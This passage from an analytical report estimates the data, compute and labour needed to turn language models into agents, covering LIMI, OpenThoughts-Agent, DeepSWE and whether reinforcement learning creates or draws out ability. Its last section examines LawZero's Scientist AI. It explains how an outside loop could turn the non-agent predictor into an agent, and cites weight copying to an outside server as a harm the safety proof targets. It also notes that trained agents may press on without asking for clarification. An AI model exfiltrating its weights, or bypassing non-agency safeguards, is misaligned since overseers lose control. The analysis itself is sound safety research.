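The demonstrations took far longer to produce. Xiao and colleagues do not report the students' hours, but if each trajectory took one student a working day, the four students needed about four weeks, on top of the time spent checking thousands of queries. For a group that already has the model, the chips and a working agent to record, this kind of conversion therefore takes weeks, most of it spent producing examples.

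### The gain on AgencyBench

The team used a version of AgencyBench with ten tasks, each in several stages. Four are programming projects, such as a chat program in C++, and six are research tasks, such as fitting a formula to scientific data or answering questions about basketball trades. An agent gets up to three rounds. The reported average combines the share of requirements it meets in the first round, its success rate within three rounds, and a measure of how many rounds it leaves unused.

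| Starting model | Examples added | AgencyBench average |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | none | 45.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 78 (LIMI) | 73.5% |
| GLM-4.5 | 260 (CC-Bench) | 29.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 7,610 (web agent) | 36.7% |
| GLM-4.5 | 10,000 (code agent) | 47.8% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | none | 17.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 78 (LIMI) | 34.3% |

Fine-tuning raised the share of requirements that GLM-4.5 met in the first round from 37.8% to 71.7%, so the improvement does not depend on the extra rounds. The paper's headline 53.7% advantage over fine-tuning on 10,000 examples is relative, and the absolute difference is 25.7 percentage points.

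Fine-tuning on two of the three rival datasets made GLM-4.5 worse, so unsuitable trajectories can damage an agent. The comparison doesn't show that fewer examples are better, because LIMI's demonstrations came from SII CLI, the team's own scaffold for agent work, while the rival sets came from other groups, which presumably used other scaffolds. A fair test of "less is more" would compare 78 examples with several thousand of the same kind. The team had several thousand more queries from its GitHub pipeline, but LIMI doesn't report such a test.

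LIMI's 21 authors include all 15 people who wrote AgencyBench, the test used here, and six of the seven who wrote SII CLI. Such overlap is common in machine learning and no sign of bad faith, but here the training data and the test closely resemble each other. The paper illustrates its queries with a Gomoku assignment that is also task 3 of AgencyBench, and the caption is about the learning signals in good demonstrations. Task 5 compares language models on DynToM, a dataset from one of the papers that supplied training queries. The Gomoku example may just be a careless choice of illustration, but Xiao and colleagues describe no check that the 78 queries are distinct from the ten tasks.

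The benchmark also has only ten tasks. If they count equally, an agent could gain about 28 points by going from zero to full marks on three of them. The same laboratory has since enlarged the benchmark. *AgencyBench* (2026) has 138 tasks in 32 scenarios, which take an average of 90 tool calls and a million tokens. A 28-point gain on that version would be much stronger evidence.

### Seven other scores

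Xiao and colleagues also ran both models on tests made by other groups. In two of the tests, the agent handles customer service, for an airline in one and a shop in the other. Five scores measure programming, from short functions to scientific computing. The paper gives averages of 43.0 for GLM-4.5 and 57.2 for LIMI, which looks like another big gain.

Those averages include the three AgencyBench measures, however, and in the September 2025 version LIMI's figure does not follow from the printed scores. Adding up the ten columns reproduces GLM-4.5's 43.0 but gives LIMI 54.0. Without AgencyBench, the means of the seven remaining scores are much closer:

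| Model | With SII CLI | Without SII CLI |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 42.1 | 48.7 |
| LIMI | 45.6 | 49.7 |

The gain is 3.4 points with the scaffold and about one point without it. With the scaffold, the smaller GLM-4.5-Air improves by 0.8 points, from 40.2 to 41.0.

The table also shows that SII CLI makes both models worse on the seven scores reported with and without it, GLM-4.5 by 6.5 points and LIMI by about 4. Xiao and colleagues conclude that SII CLI brings out LIMI's abilities, because LIMI scores 57.2 with the scaffold and 50.0 without. But only the 57.2 includes AgencyBench, so the comparison doesn't support their conclusion.

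GLM-4.5 probably lost points in the SII CLI scaffold because it had not been trained in it, and 78 demonstrations from that scaffold recovered some of them. NVIDIA's Polar project saw a similar recovery when it trained a model inside Codex. Part of LIMI's gain on AgencyBench may have the same cause. Kimi K2, which its developer had trained specifically for agent work, scored only 24.1% there, and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 11.9%. Both scores are suspiciously low for such capable models. Measuring how much of LIMI's gain is new skill would require running GLM-4.5 on AgencyBench in a scaffold that suits it.

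The seven scores are not an ideal test of agency either. GLM-4.5 already passed 90% of one set of short programming problems, so it had little room to improve, and several of the other tests don't require an agent. The customer-service tests come closest to measuring agency. With SII CLI, LIMI improved on GLM-4.5 from 28.0% to 34.0% for the airline and from 36.8% to 45.6% for the shop. Without SII CLI, the airline score rose from 32.0% to 40.0% and the shop score fell from 52.6% to 49.1%. LIMI may well have learned something that carries over to other jobs, but much less than you would expect from its AgencyBench scores.

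### An experienced student and a working teacher

GLM-4.5 already had agentic training before this fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues describe it as a model for reasoning, coding and agentic tasks that makes successful tool calls 90.6% of the time. Their evidence therefore concerns the easiest starting point, and shows how little fine-tuning a group needs to adapt such a model to a new scaffold and new kinds of work. It doesn't establish whether 78 examples would turn a model that has only ever answered questions into an agent.

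Results within the study also depended on the starting model. Fine-tuning on the same 78 examples doubled GLM-4.5-Air's score to 34.3%, which was still well below GLM-4.5's score without them.

The method also needs an existing agent to imitate. GPT-5 did the work in the demonstrations, and without it people would have had to write records of 40,000 tokens by hand, including the reasoning before each step. This requirement is a serious obstacle for whoever builds the first agent of its kind, but hardly one for later developers, since anyone who can pay for access to a leading agent, or download a good one, can record it at work.

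### OpenThoughts-Agent: 100,000 demonstrations

A June 2026 project shows how much data imitation can take when the starting model is a weaker agent. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 100,000 trajectories from their OpenThoughts-Agent project. Qwen3 models had some training in calling tools, but before this fine-tuning Qwen3-32B solved only 7.5% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks. That starting model lies somewhere between a model with agentic training and a strong model without it.

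Fine-tuning nearly doubled the model's average over seven agent benchmarks, from 22.8% to 44.8%. Its score rose from 7.5% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench, from 29.1% to 54.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 6.8% to 47.8% on a test of working with patient records. Raoof and colleagues did not look at five of the seven benchmarks until they had settled their method. The average gain on those five was 22 points, as large as on the other two, whereas LIMI's gain shrank sharply outside its own benchmark. An unfamiliar scaffold is also less likely to explain this gain than LIMI's, because Raoof and colleagues tried the models they compared in more than one scaffold and reported the best score.

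Scores kept improving with more data, up to 100,000 trajectories. Going from 31,600 to 100,000 added 7.7 points on a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified and 5 points on Terminal-Bench. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the SWE-bench score was 24.3% with 10,000 trajectories, 26.3% with 31,600 and 39.7% with 100,000. The added data had to be varied, though. When the team only recorded more attempts at the same tasks, scores stopped improving after 31,600. Scores rose again once the team had a model reword about 1,000 questions on a cryptocurrency into more than 21,000 versions, without changing the underlying problems.

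On the importance of choosing examples, the project agrees with LIMI. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 sources of tasks by training Qwen3-8B on 10,000 trajectories from each. On the SWE-bench sample, the resulting models scored anywhere from 0% to 32.3%. Longer demonstrations were better too. Keeping only trajectories with at least five turns raised the average by 3.5 points, even when the total number of tokens was the same. Other datasets for Qwen3-32B show that size alone is a poor guide:

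| Dataset | Trajectories | Average over seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 22.8% |
| SERA | 25,000 | 28.1% |
| SWE-Lego | 18,000 | 34.7% |
| Nemotron-Terminal | 264,000 | 40.9% |
| OpenThoughts-Agent | 100,000 | 44.8% |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of five candidate teachers on these benchmarks, but a student that learned from it solved only 3.8% of Terminal-Bench, compared with 8.6% for a student of the weaker GLM-4.7. One possible reason is that OpenAI hides most of its models' reasoning, so the student can copy the actions but sees little of the reasoning behind them. GLM-4.7, a successor to the model that LIMI started from, is available to download and produced the 100,000 trajectories without help from doctoral students. The finished student closed about two-thirds of the gap between Qwen3-32B's original average and GLM-4.7's 55.7%.

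The search for good data cost more than the final training run. The search took 95 trials of 160 chip-hours each, or about 15,000 chip-hours in all. If the final trajectories were about as long as those in a smaller set that the team measured, roughly 15,000 tokens each, the final run took around 1,000 chip-hours on H100s by the rule of thumb. At $3 per chip-hour, that is about $45,000 for the search and $3,000 for the run, not counting the cost of generating the trajectories. The team published its data and methods, so other groups can skip the search.

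The LIMI and OpenThoughts-Agent results are compatible if they measure different things. A few dozen demonstrations may be enough to adjust a model that can already act, while giving a weaker model broad competence takes tens of thousands. Neither project tested this directly. LIMI used only GLM-4.5 models, and Raoof and colleagues acknowledge that all their fine-tuning started from Qwen3. In their experiments, Qwen3-8B benefited from reinforcement learning only after it had learned by imitation, which suggests that demonstrations can also serve as a first stage before reinforcement learning.

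An outside group could settle much of the doubt about LIMI by running its published model on someone else's agent benchmarks. Independent tests sometimes produce lower scores than those first reported. Another team, which shares six authors with LIMI, reported a score of 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified for a model called OpenSWE-32B. Raoof and colleagues tried to reproduce this result but measured 44.0%. They used a sample of 100 tasks and lacked some details of the original setup, and they could not fully explain the gap.

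Their results also include Qwen3.5-27B, which Alibaba released in February 2026. It is smaller than Qwen3-32B and had none of this extra training, but it averaged 57.8% on the same seven benchmarks. Downloading it would have produced a better agent than fine-tuning the older model on either dataset.

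## Training an agent by reinforcement learning: DeepSWE

Every demonstration in LIMI and OpenThoughts-Agent came from a model that could already do the work. A developer without such a teacher can instead use reinforcement learning (RL) to train a model on its own attempts. In July 2025 the research team Agentica and the cloud company Together AI published a coding agent trained this way. They started from Qwen3-32B, the open model that Raoof and colleagues later fine-tuned on 100,000 demonstrations, and used only RL. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) gives the number of chips and days and lists failed experiments, so an outsider can work out most of the cost.

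### The tasks and the reward

The team took about 4,500 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of software bugs with tests. It dropped every task from a code repository that also appears in SWE-bench Verified, so that the model would not train on the repositories used to evaluate it. Each task has its own container, an isolated copy of the program with everything needed to run it. The agent has four tools: a shell, a search command, a file editor and a command to submit its work.

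An attempt scores 1 if the changed code passes a selected set of tests within five minutes. Some of these tests failed before the fix, and others passed before and must still pass. Any other attempt scores 0, even if the model finds the right file or writes a fix that nearly works.

### One training step

Each training step begins with 64 tasks and eight attempts at each, so 512 containers run at once. In each container, Qwen3-32B reads the bug report, searches the code, edits files and runs commands until it submits or reaches a limit, and then the tests run.

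Suppose that two of the eight attempts at one bug pass. The training program compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with the average of the other seven:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (1/7) Σ rⱼ, summed over the other attempts j

Each success gets an A of 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, and each failure gets 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29. The program then adjusts the weights to make the text in the two successful attempts more probable and the text in the six failures less probable. As in supervised fine-tuning, it skips the tool results. If all eight attempts fail, every A is zero.

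The method is a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which limits how much one batch can change the model. For each piece of text, let ρ be its new probability divided by its old one. Training maximises the smaller of ρA and the same product with ρ held between 1 − ε₁ and 1 + ε₂. The team raised the upper limit so that unusual actions that had worked could gain probability faster, and removed the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

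All the steps in an attempt share one score. An agent might fix the bug in its first ten steps without noticing, then edit random files until it ran out of time. The tests would still pass, so training would reinforce the pointless editing too, and over many updates such habits could make performance collapse. The team therefore updated the weights using only attempts that the agent had deliberately submitted, and ignored any that hit the limit on time, text or steps.

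The score rose over 200 such steps, which included 102,400 attempts in total, or about 23 per task. If the six days of training cover exactly those steps, each step took about 43 minutes.

### Before and after

| Measure on SWE-bench Verified | Score |
|---|---|
| Single attempt, before training | 23% |
| Single attempt, after training | 42.2% |
| Best of 16 attempts, picked by other programs | 59% |
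| Solved at least once in 16 attempts | 71.0% |

With one attempt at each bug, DeepSWE solves 42%, nearly twice its starting score. The project's headline figure of 59% requires 16 attempts at every bug and a separate system to choose among them. The 42% was a good score for an open model of its size in mid-2025, but in the team's own comparison, Devstral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, scored 46.6% in a different scaffold.

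Imitation later brought the same starting model, Qwen3-32B, to a higher score than RL had. It reached 54% after fine-tuning on the OpenThoughts-Agent demonstrations, though it also started higher, at 29.1% in its best scaffold. RL alone is therefore not obviously the better choice when a good teacher is available, but it has the advantage that it can work without one.

The team also describes habits that nobody had demonstrated to the model. The trained agent looked for the project's existing tests and wrote new ones for unusual inputs. It used about 2,000 reasoning tokens to locate a fault, but only 100 to 200 for routine steps such as searching for a term. The team selected these examples and does not report how often the habits appeared before and after training.

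### The bill

Sixty-four H100 chips running for six days use 64 × 24 × 6 = 9,216 chip-hours. The cost depends on when and how someone rents the chips. One-year contracts rose from $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The Russian news report *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) cites an index that put the H100 just under $2 in January and close to $3 by August. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price to $4.50 on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The run costs about $27,600 at $3 per chip-hour, and from about $16,000 at $1.70 to about $41,000 at $4.50.

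The containers add little to this cost. They ran on ordinary processors, and the team mentions a cluster that could grow beyond 1,000 cores. At Nebius's new rate of 1.5 cents per virtual core per hour, 1,000 cores would cost about $2,200 for six days, plus memory and storage.

The largest omission is the model itself. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). By the same rule of thumb as for LIMI, pretraining the 32-billion-parameter version took

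6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations.

At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, an H100 would need about 4.8 million hours to train the model DeepSWE started from, which would cost roughly $14 million at $3 an hour. DeepSWE's final run used about 1/500 as much chip time. The team paid nothing for the starting model because Alibaba releases it for free, but a developer whose strong model has yet to be trained has to include this cost.

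The team also did not have to build the tasks from scratch, since two of its members had helped build R2E-Gym earlier. The team tried two other collections, SWE-Smith and SWE-Gym, but saw little improvement, often because all the attempts at a task failed. An organisation that wants an agent for insurance claims or network defence has no comparable collection to download, and must build thousands of scored tasks of suitable difficulty before the six days of training can start.

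Some of the team's other runs failed. Besides the other task collections, the team tried RL with the model's reasoning mode switched off, which helped little. It also tried RL on four versions of Qwen3-32B that had first learned from Claude's trajectories, and none improved after 100 steps. If those four runs stopped at 100 steps and each step took as much chip time as in the final run, they used about 18,400 chip-hours, worth about $55,000 at $3 per chip-hour. Failures of this kind are common. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) documents runs in which small models ended up writing tool calls that contained only an end-of-turn marker.

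Together AI credits eight people with major contributions. Their work included rebuilding the system that launches containers, because launching thousands at once had crashed the original. The report doesn't list their working hours, but if each person spent two months on the project at $200,000 a year, the labour would have cost about $270,000, ten times the price of the final run.

### How much of an agent Qwen3-32B already was

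Together AI describes DeepSWE as trained "from scratch" with RL. That is true of Together AI's own training, but Alibaba had already trained the starting model, Qwen3-32B, extensively. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes four stages of training after pretraining for the flagship models, and a process that takes less compute, in which six smaller models learn from larger ones. Qwen3-32B almost certainly went through all four stages, since it is not among the six and served as one of their teachers. The last stage was RL on more than 20 kinds of task. In one of them, called "Agent Ability", the model called tools over many turns and responded to real results.

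So Qwen3-32B already had some agentic training before DeepSWE. Alibaba doesn't say how much, but the model's starting score of 23% suggests that it hadn't had much practice at repairing software. DeepSWE therefore shows how much training it takes to turn a general model with some experience of tools into a specialist. A model that has only ever answered questions could need more, and RL might not get started at all.

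*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, a submission to the ICLR 2026 conference, describes training two small models to solve problems with tools and testing them on competition mathematics. Both models first learned from demonstrations, then trained with the same algorithm on the same varied set of 30,000 problems. Qwen3-4B improved steadily, but the older Qwen2.5-7B stayed near zero reward. It began to improve after the researchers had it attempt every problem eight times, discarded those it always or never solved, and chose an easier mix from the rest. The weaker model could therefore still be trained, but choosing its problems took extra work.

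### What developers of leading models spend

Developers of leading models seldom publish how much computing they use for RL, and the clearest figures date from 2025. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that training its V3.2 model after pretraining had taken more than a tenth as much computing as pretraining. It had earlier put the pretraining of V3, on which V3.2 builds, at about 2.66 million chip-hours. A tenth of that is about 270,000 chip-hours, nearly thirty times DeepSWE's final run. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart in which RL used about as much computing as pretraining. A launch slide is weaker evidence than a technical report, but both suggest that RL had come to account for a substantial share of the computing used in training.

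Training environments have also become a large expense. *The Information* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Public collections of environments have grown too. A comparison in AlphaNeural's *OpenSWE* lists 4,600 tasks from 10 repositories for the part of R2E-Gym that DeepSWE used, and 100,000 tasks from 5,200 repositories for the newer Scale-SWE.

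Spending a few tens of thousands of dollars can still improve an agent a lot within one kind of work. *Environments as Scaffold* (2026) reports that RL raised Qwen3-4B's average on a set of multi-turn tasks from 23.6% to 47.8% and Qwen3-8B's from 27.2% to 48.1%, close to GPT-5.4 on the same tasks. It calls the result specialised skill and warns that agents trained with its richer feedback may continue a task when they should ask for clarification. *EnvFactory* (2026) measures the effects of imitation and RL separately. On a test of multi-turn tool use, imitation raised Qwen3-4B from 33.5% to 44.3%, and RL then added 4.3 points.

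All these projects started with a free model that had some practice using tools, and a set of tasks that a program could score. With these, a small team can make a competent specialist in about a week of final training. None of the projects produced an agent that could handle unfamiliar work as well as a leading commercial model does, and nothing suggests that repeating DeepSWE's run a few times would produce one.

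### Does RL add ability or draw it out?

DeepSWE's score nearly doubled in six days. Qwen3-32B may have learned to fix bugs that it couldn't fix before, or it may have already been able to fix them occasionally, and RL made the successful approaches more frequent. If the second explanation is right, a good tool model has most of an agent's skill before it is trained as one.

To separate the two, researchers give a model many tries at each problem. If the model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k independent tries, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 tries. If training raises p to 40%, the single-try score grows twentyfold, but pass@128 rises only from about 92% to nearly 100%, because the model could already solve the problem.

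*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual puzzles. The trained models solved more problems when given one try, but with tens or hundreds of tries, the untrained models caught up and usually overtook them. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model solved around 9% more problems in 128 tries than its trained counterpart. RL had made the model more likely to use approaches that usually worked and less likely to try others that occasionally did. Yue and colleagues found that learning from a stronger teacher model, by contrast, could add solutions that the student lacked.

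One objection is that more tries allow more lucky guesses, because a wrong argument in mathematics can still end in the right number. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) raises this objection and cites a trained model that kept its lead over the untrained one even when both had many tries. The test was LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent programming problems whose answers are hard to guess. Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses. They read the untrained model's reasoning on the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and for 24 of 25 they found at least one valid solution. Guessing can't explain much of their result on those problems, though it may matter more on other tests.

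The other main reply is that the RL runs were too short. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Liu and colleagues in which longer training on unfamiliar kinds of reasoning problems led to solutions that the starting model lacked entirely. This is compatible with Yue and colleagues' results, which concern runs published by early 2025. They named longer training and interaction over many turns as two ways past the limit they had found.

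### The dispute moves to agents

Yue and colleagues' problems each called for a single answer, whereas an agent can use what it finds in one step to choose the next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested whether this difference changes the outcome in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 200 questions that need a search tool, once by imitation and once by RL. They then gave each version 64 tries at each of 300 new problems, 100 from each of three types. The hardest search type includes questions such as "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", where the agent needs the result of the first query to write the second.

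| Problems solved at least once in 64 tries | Before training | After imitation | After RL | Gained and lost through RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics without tools | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 and 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 and 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 and 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL gives agents new capabilities when a task requires a chain of steps, but the counts are too small to support this. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split of five to one or more lopsided would still occur by chance about 22% of the time. In mathematics, which the training did not include, three problems were gained and three were lost. A problem that the untrained model solves once in 200 tries would also look new here, because 64 tries would miss it 73% of the time. The training run was hardly successful either, since with a single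 try the RL version solved 33.5% of dependent searches, slightly below the untrained model's 36.3%.

Zhai and colleagues' analysis supports the other reading. They found that RL shifted probability towards approaches the model already used, without adding much to the range. The comparison with imitation is more convincing. On dependent searches, the RL-trained model solved nine problems that the imitation-trained model did not, and failed on only one that the imitation-trained model solved. Imitation also cut the average number of different search sequences per problem from 40 to 15. Its demonstrations came from annotated answers rather than from a working agent, which probably explains why imitation narrowed the model here, whereas learning from a strong teacher broadened the model in Yue and colleagues' study.

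*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* reports larger effects. A permissive form of GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's average on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 33% to 71% in 450 steps. The share of problems it solved at least once in 32 tries also rose by more than ten points. With a more restrictive form, the average rose less and that share did not grow in the same way, so whether RL widens the range of problems a model can solve depends partly on the settings. Before the permissive run began, however, the model could already solve 76% of the problems at least once, which is more than its average afterwards, so most of the gain in its average could have come from problems it could already sometimes solve.

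For runs of DeepSWE's size, I-can't-do-it-at-all to can-do-it is thus the smaller part of what RL has been shown to achieve.

Most of the measured gain comes from problems that the model could already solve occasionally. DeepSWE could provide a better test of this. It solved 71% of SWE-bench Verified problems at least once in 16 attempts, but the text of its report gives no matching figure for Qwen3-32B. Measuring that would take 8,000 attempts, 16 at each of the benchmark's 500 problems. At the average chip time per attempt in DeepSWE's training, this would use about 720 chip-hours and cost $2,200 at $3 per chip-hour.

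### Predicting agents from exam questions: PACE

If RL mostly draws out ability, a model's answers to ordinary questions should predict how good an agent it would make. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) seem at first to confirm this in *PACE*. They took 14 recent models and 19 benchmarks that don't require a model to act over many steps, on subjects such as logic, programming and following instructions. For each of four agent benchmarks, they picked the 100 items from those 19 that best predicted the models' scores, then tested the method on each model after fitting it to the other 13. The predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points on average. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings averaged 0.81, but was only 0.67 on SWE-bench Verified.

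But the 14 models include GPT-5.2 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3 Coder, which their developers sell or publish for agent work. A developer with good data and plenty of chips will tend to produce a model that does well on both exams and agent tasks, so the two scores would rise together whether or not the ability to act as an agent comes from separate training. Measuring what agentic training contributes would require a sample that includes strong models that never had it.

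The chosen items also don't seem to measure the skills an agent needs. Of the 100 items for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of text and code, 65 test image understanding and only seven test writing code. Song and colleagues explain that nearly all the models can write code, so coding items don't separate them as the visual puzzles do. The items therefore indicate whether a model is strong in general. Predictions based on them could be badly wrong for a model like DeepSeek R1, which excelled at mathematics but scored zero in SWE-agent's loop. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow for models trained differently, which includes a tool model that has never practised acting as an agent.

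### Why the length of the task matters

If RL brings out ability the model already has, someone with a strong tool model can perhaps turn it into a usable agent in a few weeks on a modest budget. If RL has to add ability, the time and money needed grow with the length of the task, because longer tasks require more of what the model lacks, such as keeping track of a plan or noticing an early mistake.

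Arithmetic suggests that the distance grows with task length even on the first view. Suppose a model takes an acceptable step 95% of the time and one bad step ruins the attempt. It finishes a 20-step task 36% of the time, which gives RL plenty of successes to reinforce. It finishes a 200-step task about once in 28,500 attempts, so a batch of eight attempts will almost always contain eight failures, and RL can hardly begin even though the model is capable of every step. Raising the reliability of each step to 99.5% would raise the success rate on the 200-step task to 37%.

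Real agents can recover from many bad steps, so the true decline is gentler. Developers can also start with shorter tasks or give credit for partial progress. The DeepSWE team thinks R2E-Gym worked best because its tasks let the model move from easier problems to harder ones. Someone has to build a similar range of tasks for each new kind of work, and longer tasks take longer to check. DeepSWE had a limit of 20 minutes for generating an attempt and could score it with five minutes of tests. Making 102,400 attempts at a week-long job would be much harder, even for an owner with plenty of chips.

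## A model designed not to be an agent: Scientist AI

The developers in the earlier cases did not object to people turning their models into agents, and most had trained the models with this in mind. A developer who does object could try to design a model that is hard to convert. The most detailed plan for a powerful AI that is not an agent is Scientist AI. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed it in the 2025 paper that divided agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, with few affordances and no goals. Bengio now develops it at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal.

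LawZero is still building Scientist AI, and *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) says much work remains, so the evidence here concerns a design and not a tested system. A finished Scientist AI would be a strong model without agentic training. Until it exists, anyone hoping to convert it into an agent has no strong model to start from.

### How the system would work

Ordinary language models learn to continue text, so a web full of pages claiming that the Earth is flat would make them more likely to repeat the claim. LawZero plans to rewrite the training data first, in a step called *contextualization*, which attributes each claim to its source. "Newton has an apple" becomes "Newton said in 1666 that he had an apple", which can be true even if he had none. Only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements remain as plain facts. Bengio, Richardson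 and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, apply this to a Flat Earth Society web page. The rewritten data records only that the society made its claim in 2025, and the system has to work out from everything else how likely the claim is to be true. They specify what contextualization must achieve but give no finished method for it.

The *estimator*, which the 2026 paper's authors call the Predictor, takes a question with some context and returns a probability. Its target is the answer that Bayes' rule gives for the data. Suppose that a bridge is closed on 10% of days. Someone posts online that it is closed on 90% of the days when it is, and on 5% of the days when it is open. After such a post, the probability that the bridge is closed is

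(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 67%.

The system treats the post as evidence but does not accept it as fact. With millions of records instead of one post, exact calculation is impossible, so a neural network has to approximate the answer.

The *generator* produces possible explanations for the estimator to consider. For the bridge, one might be that there was a gale last night. Say the estimator puts the chance of a gale at two in three, and the chance that the bridge is closed at 90% with a gale and 20% without one. The weighted average is ⅔ × 90% + ⅓ × 20% ≈ 67%, which may be more accurate than the network's direct guess. Misleading explanations from the generator are acceptable because the estimator determines how much weight each one gets.

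*Consequence invariance* means that training never uses the effects of the system's answers. Suppose the system publicly forecasts that shops will run out of flour, people rush to buy flour, and the shops run out. Training that rewarded forecasts for coming true would encourage more forecasts like this. LawZero would instead train the estimator on a fixed set of past records. The shortage could enter the data for a later training run, but only as an ordinary record.

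The estimator still has to predict what its own answers will do. It does this by considering hypothetical answers, such as how likely a shortage would be if the published figure were 10%. A forecast q is consistent if

q = P(shortage | the system publishes q).

Both 10% and 90% might satisfy this equation. Outside code then chooses between them using written rules that people can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that making these hypothetical estimates accurate is still an open problem.

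In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues also express consequence invariance as a symmetry. If two futures are mirror images and equally likely beforehand, a predictor should treat them alike. Their example is a number that moves up or down by one at each step, with odds that the published forecast can shift. A predictor with this symmetry has to pull the number towards −5 as strongly as towards +5, so it cannot steer the number to +5 from every position. They acknowledge that it could still steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image. They require the symmetry only of the training process, because a half-trained predictor will almost certainly break it somewhere.

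### Renaming forty photos

Bengio and colleagues conceded in 2025 that outside code could get around this design by repeatedly querying the system about what an agent would do and carrying out the answers.

Suppose the goal is to rename 40 holiday photos so that each file name starts with the photo's date. A short program stores the goal and a record of everything done so far. It gets five possible next commands from the generator, then uses the estimator to get the probability that a careful assistant with this goal would choose each one. It runs the most probable command, adds the output to the record and repeats the process.

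In the first round, the most probable command reads the date that the camera stored in each photo. The next command renames the files, but it stops after 12 because two photos from the same day would get the same name. The program adds the error message to the record. The estimator should now give a low probability to repeating that command and a high probability to one that numbers the photos within each day and skips the 12 files already renamed. If it does, the program runs the new command, checks the folder and stops.

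This is the agent loop from the bug-fixing example, with a round of questions in place of a single call to the model. The whole system is an agent, even though the estimator inside it is not.

### What the loop lacks

The loop would be slow. If the estimator averages over 20 explanations for each of five candidate commands, choosing one command takes 100 evaluations, and a job of 30 commands takes 3,000. A model trained to act writes the 30 commands directly. Running the evaluations in parallel would shorten the wait, but the owner would still pay for all of them.

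The estimator would also have no practice with tools. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* stresses that the developers never train the estimator to act in the world. It would know something about tools, because its data would include records of their use, and Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn from these what a command is likely to return. But a model may not apply what it knows while it is acting. In the work that preceded AutoOnboarder, leading models could spot most errors in patient records but missed nearly all of them while operating a browser. The drop might be smaller with the photo loop, because it turns every decision into a question and the estimator has practised answering questions, but nobody has tested it.

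The loop is probably weakest at recovering from errors. Records of people using tools show how people recover from human mistakes, but few of those records resemble the mistakes the loop will make. RL could train the estimator on the loop's mistakes, but consequence invariance rules out RL. Even a good estimator can't help if the generator never produces the right repair.

Someone who finds the loop too slow could train a faster model on its successful trajectories, as LIMI did with GPT-5's. The faster model would be an ordinary agent, with none of Scientist AI's structure.

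### The 2026 safety argument

In July 2026 the developers announced a mathematical case for the design's safety in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). It concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident. In the paper itself, Bengio and colleagues first fix a harmful event, such as the system copying its weights to an outside server. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, with a safety filter in place, raises the log-odds of this event by more than a set limit compared with a system that never answers. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). They then prove that, at every step of training,

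P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

When randomly initialised networks are grouped by how well they fit the training target, R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous networks within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

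The case for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Scientist AI that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, the Scientist AI might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them. If one network in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of networks making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, a decimal point followed by 19,999 zeros and a one.

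They offer this only as an illustration, and the proof does not assume independence. In practice, a network's mistakes are often correlated. A network that underrates a particular warning sign will probably do so in thousands of conversations, so the real share could be vastly larger. They acknowledge a version of this problem in their appendix, in which the harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the fit to the training target.

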